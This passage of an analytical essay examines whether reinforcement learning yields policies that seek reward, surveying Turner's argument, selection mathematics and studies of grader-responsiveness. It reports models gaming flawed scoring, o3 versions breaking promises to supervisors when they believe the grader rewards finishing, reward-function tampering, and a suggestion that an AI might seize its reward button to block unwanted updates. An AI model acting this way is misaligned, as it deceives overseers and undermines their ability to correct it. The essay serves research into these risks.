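To find out whether a policy uses reward as evidence or seeks it, an experimenter has to create a situation where the two would lead to different actions. Suppose the rubbish robot has a recurrent network and can see a display of its last reward. On some days wrappers earn reward in the bin and on others in the crate, so the robot has to try one and check the display. In a few training episodes, the experimenter pulls a lever that sets the display to 1, or visibly switches it off. The learner leaves these episodes out of its updates, but they stay in the recurrent network's memory, and the robot will do better later that day if it doesn't treat a reading set by the lever as evidence of where wrappers earn reward. The robot can therefore learn what the lever does without any training for or against pulling it.

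The experimenter then freezes the parameters and offers the robot a choice. It can pull the lever and leave the wrapper on the floor or, with the display off, put the wrapper where it belongs that day. The robot has no reason to pull the lever if the display matters to it only as evidence about where wrappers go, but it should pull the lever if it seeks high readings. This is Turner's test for a reward optimizer, with the number on the display as the reward, since that is the only reward left to seek once the parameters are frozen.

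A robot that ignored the lever might just have no habit of pulling levers. Training should therefore include other levers that help with the task, such as one that opens the bin. The experimenter should also check that the frozen robot still moves from the bin to the crate when the readings change. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues ran such a test, and their networks could get the reward signal only by doing the task.

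### Language models that learn from their own attempts

A language model's context, the text it can read as it writes, can also hold a record of actions and rewards. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put a model's earlier answers and their scores in its prompt and asked it to try again. They did not train the model to learn this way. In the Game of 24, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of problems this way within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when its attempts were independent and 47% when it revised its answers using its own written criticism. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, so it improved without outside feedback. Setting every score to zero made performance worse, which suggests the scores mattered.

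The later study *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much rewards in the prompt matter in general. The researchers kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but reversed, randomized or removed their rewards. On two sets of programming problems and a simulated science environment, Qwen-3.5-9B improved almost as much with false rewards as with true ones. The researchers also gave six models a fixed set of attempts at 60 programming problems, for 360 model-problem pairs. Seeing the attempts with true rewards raised the score in 147 pairs, but in only 14 of these did true rewards beat both random and reversed ones. Ties counted against the true rewards, so this figure may understate their effect.

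As expected, Qwen-3.5-9B was slightly more likely to repeat an attempt with a high reward and slightly less likely to repeat one with a low reward. But this effect was at most about 14% as large as the effect of including the attempt in the prompt at all. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained to learn from rewards in context. Song and colleagues used a different main model, showed it more of its earlier attempts and told it when to explore, any of which could explain why the scores had more effect in their study. They also had a model write abstracts for papers published after its training data ended. The model's abstracts kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent attempts soon stopped producing better results. Because the model could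 not have remembered these abstracts, the improvement is better evidence that it was learning from the scores.

Other researchers have trained language models to improve between attempts. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task, with its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them in the context. The learner credited actions in the first attempt with 0.6 of the reward from the second and 0.36 of the reward from the third. The table compares this with the best ordinary reinforcement learning, which credited each attempt separately. It gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three:

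| Task | Ordinary, one | Ordinary, three | Across attempts, one | Across attempts, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (finding products) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts did worse on the first attempt but much better by the third. A longer credit horizon should produce this pattern, since it makes it worthwhile to give up some immediate reward to gather information.

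The ability can carry over to new tasks. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, and tested it with frozen parameters on two others. On the third attempt it solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind codes, compared with 45% and 21% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games. *MAGE*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses only the final episode's reward as the training objective, so a reward in an earlier episode helps only by giving the model information it can use in the final one.

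These models may be learning mostly from information other than reward. A failed route through a maze shows where the walls are, and Mastermind gives a clue after every guess. Reversing the rewards in the context, as Kwon and colleagues did for untrained models, would show how much the trained models rely on reward.

### Where the responsiveness is

Training can give a policy with memory some of the training loop's responsiveness to reward. By Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, such a policy can itself be an agent, rather than only inheriting agency from the training process.

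A frozen policy that learns through its memory can still lack much of the training loop's flexibility. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on bandit arms with linked reward probabilities did worse on arms whose probabilities were independent. A robot trained in rooms where the reward is always for the bin or the crate might never try a shelf, and if it did, the result might not change its memory in a way that led it to return. If its parameters were still being updated, a single rewarded visit would make it more likely to choose the shelf again. Clearing the robot's memory also erases whatever it has learned that day, while a change to its parameters remains.

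Gwern suggests that even a memoryless network might learn to adapt quickly if training continued through enough swaps. It could reach parameters from which a few updates reliably flip its choice, so that the updates served as its memory. MAML trains for this kind of sensitivity directly. If the sensitivity arose under the standard policy gradient, the network would stop adapting once its parameters were frozen.

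## What the training loop's relation to reward implies about the trained policy

When the rewards for two actions swap, the training loop starts to favour the other action, but a frozen policy without memory behaves as before. A process that steers towards one thing can produce something that pursues another, so the fact that training pushes towards reward doesn't by itself show that the trained policy will pursue reward. People who expect trained systems to seek reward often make this inference. They could be right about the outcome, but they need a further argument for it.

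### A slide about maximizing reward

In a retrospective comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes a talk that Yoshua Bengio gave at an alignment workshop. Turner took one slide to mean that reinforcement learning trains policies to maximize reward, and he objected during questions. Bengio was incredulous. A reader later suggested that Bengio might have meant that training looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, while Turner meant that the policy doesn't aim at reward when it runs. Turner replied that Bengio was clearly talking about trained policies and how they would act outside the situations they trained in, although he later seemed to back down.

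Whatever Bengio meant, one of these statements can be true while the other is false. Suppose the rubbish robot trains with the reward button behind glass, so it can get a press only by binning the wrapper. Training might produce a robot that puts wrappers in bins, or one that does whatever gets the button pressed. The two robots would behave identically throughout training. The loop steers towards reward in both cases, because it would have produced a robot that used the crate if the person had rewarded that instead.

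Now the developers freeze the robot's policy, remove the glass and give the robot Turner's choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. A robot that just puts wrappers in bins will bin the wrapper. Its policy doesn't pursue reward, even though the training that produced it steered towards reward.

The LessWrong post that treats learning and acting as two optimization processes distinguishes target states from success metrics. A target state is something an agent's actions aim to bring about, such as a wrapper in the bin. A success metric is the quantity that determines which target states the agent learns to aim at. On this view, Turner is right that reward usually isn't a target state, but it is still an optimization target in the sense of a success metric.

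One of the post's arguments for calling reward the loop's success metric is that agents that never stop learning need a common measure of value to weigh what they already know how to get against what they might discover. This describes a dual controller well, and perhaps an animal, but not an ordinary on-policy learner, which explores only because its policy is random and gives actions no credit for information. The reward swap is a better argument for the claim.

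### Reward as a ranking of outcomes

If reward is the loop's success metric, Turner's claim that reward does not express how good outcomes are also looks doubtful. Expected return, Σ p_θ(τ)R(τ), has the same form as expected utility, with each trajectory's return in place of its utility. When a learner credits the whole episode without discounting, its average update raises this sum. The returns then rank outcomes for the loop, since a different ranking would lead it to a different policy. Turner's original wording, that reward is not an optimization target at all, is wrong about such a loop.

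But the ranking applies to whole trajectories, and the individual rewards can change a lot without affecting it. Suppose the developers give the robot 0.1 for picking up the wrapper and take away 0.1 when it lets go, wherever the wrapper lands. As long as the robot always lets go before the episode ends, every trajectory has the same return as before. Yet a learner that credits each action only with its immediate reward will now learn to pick wrappers up, because doing so earns 0.1 while driving past earns 0. Without the bonus, both earn 0, so the updates don't favour picking up the wrapper.

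The developers chose the 0.1 reward for its effect on learning, not because anyone thinks holding a wrapper is good. Turner thinks they should choose all rewards this way. He calls this practice, reward shaping, the most prominent exception to the habit of treating rewards as preferences. The prisoner's dilemma against a past self supports a similar point, because REINFORCE and Q-learning could learn opposite behaviour from the same rewards.

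A reward function alone therefore doesn't determine what a training loop steers towards, though some loops do rank outcomes by their return. Turner's newer wording, that reward does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI, is about the policy, so a loop can rank outcomes by return without contradicting it.

### Selection for whatever comes with reward

One critic of Turner's essay argued that selection connects the training loop to the policy. On this view, a system that understands the world well will get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first strategy over time.

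The first of Turner's two replies is that the same argument would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, produced people who primarily pursue it. The critic answered that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. The critic also doubted that human brains are a good guide, because they are the product of more than reinforcement learning. The evolution example shows that selecting for something can fail to produce a mind that pursues it, but it is weak evidence about how often this will happen with AI.

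Turner's second reply is that selection for reward doesn't favor reward-seeking over seeking anything else that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal. If the goal is also the only red object around, it is equally selection for reaching red objects.

The critic replies that hardly anything always accompanies reward except reward itself. Task completion always accompanies reward only if the scoring is perfect, which is a very strong assumption. For example, a model trained on human ratings can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer the rater will prefer.

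Suppose the person at the button only glances at the floor, and the wrapper lies beside a rug in one episode in ten. Trying to bin the wrapper earns a press 80% of the time, while pushing it under the rug always earns one. A robot that always tries to bin the wrapper has an expected return of 0.8, while one that chooses the action it expects is most likely to earn a press gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82.

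The Price equation, from population genetics, shows how much difference such an advantage makes. Let r be the reward of a piece of behaviour and r̄ the current average reward. Let z be 1 if the behaviour has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose an update multiplies each probability p by 1 + η(r − r̄), where η is the step size. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the share of behaviour with the trait, Z, changes by

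ΔZ = η Σ p z (r − r̄) = η Cov(z, r)

The covariance Cov(z, r) is positive if the trait tends to come with high reward. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals Z(1 − Z) times the difference in average reward between behaviour with the trait and behaviour without it.

Suppose the robot follows the reward-aimed rule in 1% of episodes and the binning rule in the rest. With η = 1, the first update raises the reward-aimed rule's share by only about 0.02 percentage points, but the share reaches half after about 230 updates. If the scoring were perfect, the two rules would earn the same reward, and the share would stay at 1% apart from random variation.

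The natural policy gradient produces updates of roughly this form. The plain policy gradient is slower for rare behaviour, and with a single parameter it would take about 5,400 updates to reach half. When there are more than two options, it can also temporarily make a better-than-average action rarer, so the equation is an approximation for most training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a small policy with a fixed table of actions. The policy trains with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action, not on a separate trait that the experimenters make either more or less common among high-quality actions. The trait spreads when it is more common among those actions and declines when it is less common, closely following the equation's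 prediction. Training cannot create the trait if no available action has it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar mathematics to the training of a full language model. GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The covariance of reward with itself is σ², so dividing by σ makes average reward rise at a rate proportional to σ. It stops rising once all the answers to a prompt score the same. Beam's developers fitted the one unknown constant on a single training run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The developers could also predict a behaviour after reinforcement learning better by combining how common it was beforehand with its advantage under the reward function.

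Both results support Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with it. In the table experiment, the trait spread even though it contributed nothing to reward. The same equation also supports the critic, because under it a rule that aims at reward has an advantage wherever the scoring and the task diverge.

The rug example doesn't settle the matter for the critic, though, because the robot could instead learn to bin the wrapper unless it lies beside the rug, and in that case to push it under. This habit also earns 0.82, without the robot considering the button or the person. Selection favours this habit and the reward-aimed rule equally over plain binning, so which one takes over depends on how common each was at the start and how easily the network can learn it. Another participant in the discussion noted that regularization (any pressure in training towards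 simpler or smaller changes) could even favour a rule that earns slightly less.

### What convergence would establish

A convergence theorem could give a more direct link. Suppose the robot can reach the button during training, and pressing it works every time while binning works 80% of the time. If the learner is certain to arrive at the best policy, the robot will reliably press the button, which makes it a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

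Turner answers that the theorems' conditions don't hold. His example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of each situation's value and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If you used it, and taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the drug's value would eventually spread back to your current situation and you would set off to get it. Real agents learn from what they try instead of consulting a complete table of the world, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

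This is a good reply to the claim that convergence guarantees a reward optimizer. But a policy can find the button without trying everything. If it presses the button a few times by accident, ordinary updates will make pressing more likely. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can model what pressing would do.

By that stage, he expects, a robot trained to care about wrappers would decline to press the button, for the same reason that his raspberry-seeking policy avoids the blueberry. His collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse. That would be power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but either motive could lead the AI to take the button from its operator.

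Even if a policy would decline to press a button that gives it reward directly, this does little to stop it from exploiting small gaps between the scoring and the task, such as sweeping dirt under the rug. The policy comes across these gaps during ordinary exploration, and it will often have learned to exploit them before it could decide not to.

Convergence also does not determine what a policy would do outside training. If the button is behind glass and the scoring is perfect, the robot that puts wrappers in bins and the robot that seeks button presses are both optimal.

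### One rule for many environments

The rug habit is useful only in a room with a rug. Developers train language models on many different tasks, and each may have its own gap between what the developers want and what the scoring measures. A model could learn a separate trick for each gap, or it could learn to work out what the scoring measures and act on that in every task.

The behavioral selection model, a framework published on LessWrong in December 2025, describes this kind of competition. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes its main definitions. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as the routine for grabbing trash in Turner's original essay. Selection increases or decreases a pattern's influence, which is how much removing the pattern would change the AI's action probabilities.

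The framework keeps Turner's picture of reward strengthening particular computations but drops the assumption that thoughts about reward need special treatment. Like any other pattern, "work out what earns a press and do that" will gain influence if the actions it produces lead training to strengthen it.

A simple calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose that each update in which a pattern proves useful multiplies its weight by 1.1, and that a local trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the reward-aimed pattern. If all 100 updates come from one environment, both patterns grow by the same factor and the trick stays 1,000 times as heavy. If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick is useful in only ten updates, while the reward-aimed pattern is useful in all 100. The reward-aimed pattern's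 weight therefore grows by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, relative to each trick's, and ends up more than five times as large.

*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. However rare reward-seeking reasoning was at the start, it came to dominate if training was varied enough. Plotted against initial frequency on logarithmic scales, the variety required was close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in initial frequency multiplied the required variety by roughly the same factor.

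Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general account. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework itself on several training set-ups, but the prediction about reward-seeking still depends on how common reward-seeking is to begin with and how much it helps.

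Turner had considered this possibility in 2022, writing that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward across many tasks, while reinforcing each task-specific habit only narrowly. He replied, as before, that such a curriculum selects equally for doing the rewarded activities, and that a motive to get reward is only one possible cause of them.

A reader of *Physics of RL* raised a related objection. Arithmetic, reading instructions carefully and checking one's work also help in many environments, and nobody would call them reward-seeking. Training on varied environments favours general strategies, and understanding what users want and trying to provide it is also a general strategy. A model that did this would lose out to a reward-seeker only where the scoring departs from what users want. How often this happens, and in how many environments, may therefore matter more than variety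 alone.

### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the scoring matches the intention. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents the process that scores its outputs (its grader) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

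Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the same model on different collections of invented documents. One collection implies that the grader rewards, say, finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other collection reverses the two preferences. Both copies then face the same task, where they have to choose between the two. The direction in which their choices differ should indicate whether the model follows the grader or the leadership. The researchers used training documents instead of a statement in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognize it as a test.

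They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
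|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Over the run, the change was in how much its honesty depended on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

A second set of tests used arbitrary points of programming style, such as whether to use double quotes. The documents gave the grader one preference and the users or developers the other. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preference more. When the documents instead gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. This difference makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing facts from the documents.

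Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. So a policy that learns to exploit particular scoring gaps can become more responsive to graders in general, which is the step from the rug habit to the reward-aimed rule.

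The effect may depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One attempt by a student is limited evidence, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes a model more responsive to its grader. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain the result, or the earlier finding might not be general.

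These experiments don't force the choice between reward and task that Turner's definition depends on. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 broke its promise to finish the task, so reward and task didn't conflict. The style experiments are closer to Turner's test, since double quotes don't affect whether the code works. But the model could satisfy the grader and still write working code, so it didn't have to give up the task there either.

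Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself from one that uses approval to get something else. A thought experiment from the debate over Turner's essay shows how different these can be. Alien scientists train a human captive to predict their texts, and they operate on the captive's brain after each mistake. If the aliens leave the answers in view, the captive may copy them to avoid surgery. The captive attends closely to the score but places no value on it, and would stop copying if the surgery stopped.

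The test can also count a model as following the users when its reasoning was about the grader. In some transcripts, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward it for siding with users.

### What Turner has revised

By late 2025, language models were often exploiting flaws in their scoring, for example by writing code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this had refuted his 2022 essay. In a follow-up that December, he replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. Reward optimization means trying to increase the numerical signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to do what the scoring rewards. He thought nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming, and that his 2022 essay had been only about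 reward optimization.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, instead distinguishes reward hacking, which is an unintended action that earns high reward, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. Either can occur without the other. A program trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by going in circles instead of racing, but it had no concept of reward. A language model that refrained from cheating on a test because it expected a grader to notice would be reward-seeking, even though its behaviour would be exactly what the developers wanted.

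The second case is also hard to train away. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what its grader wants, its answers score as well as those of a model with the intended motives. The covariance in the Price equation is then zero, so the updates don't make reward-seeking rarer.

Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to seek it early in training, when it would not yet have a concept of reward. People, similarly, come to care about friends and food long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the first update and gain strength. This also weakens the comparison with evolution, since our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness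 for selection to work on.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for this reason and two others. First, language models have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and they may act it out once they regard themselves as clever AIs. Second, he now thinks it is easier than he expected to give a model the goals developers want, including the goal of getting reward, which they might only have to ask for.

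He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible demonstration of a system that, in over 70% of cases and across varied tasks, chooses to get more reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without the extra reward. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encourage it, and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. For a further prediction to fail, there would also have to be evidence that the behaviour did not come from stories about AI, which researchers could provide by reproducing it in a model that had never read any.

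As support, Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which trained versions of Claude on tasks they could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave them an opportunity to edit their own reward function. The models edited it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's prediction, but the models were much weaker than current ones, and the trials tested only tampering. Turner notes that a system could also optimize reward without tampering, by choosing actions because they maximize it. In 2025 he knew of no experiments on this, and no reliable way to tell why a model had acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely, repeating something from its training data, or pursuing reward for the sake of another goal.

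Højmark and colleagues' method partly answers this problem, because it changes the model's belief and measures what the model does, regardless of what it writes. Their results for o3 don't meet Turner's criteria, because the tests didn't measure whether the model tried to influence its reward signal. In one transcript, though, a late version of o3 did give up the task for reward when the user asked for an odd number but the prompt revealed that a grader rewarded even ones. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, "specification gaming" is an incomplete description of the model's behaviour, because a collection of separate tricks would not have changed when the model read that its grader favoured double quotes.

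Turner's criteria for what would prove him wrong are also narrower than his 2022 definition, which doesn't mention influencing the signal. A model that always produced whatever it predicted its grader would reward, even when that meant abandoning the task, would fit the definition. But if it never interfered with the grader, it would not disprove his prediction.
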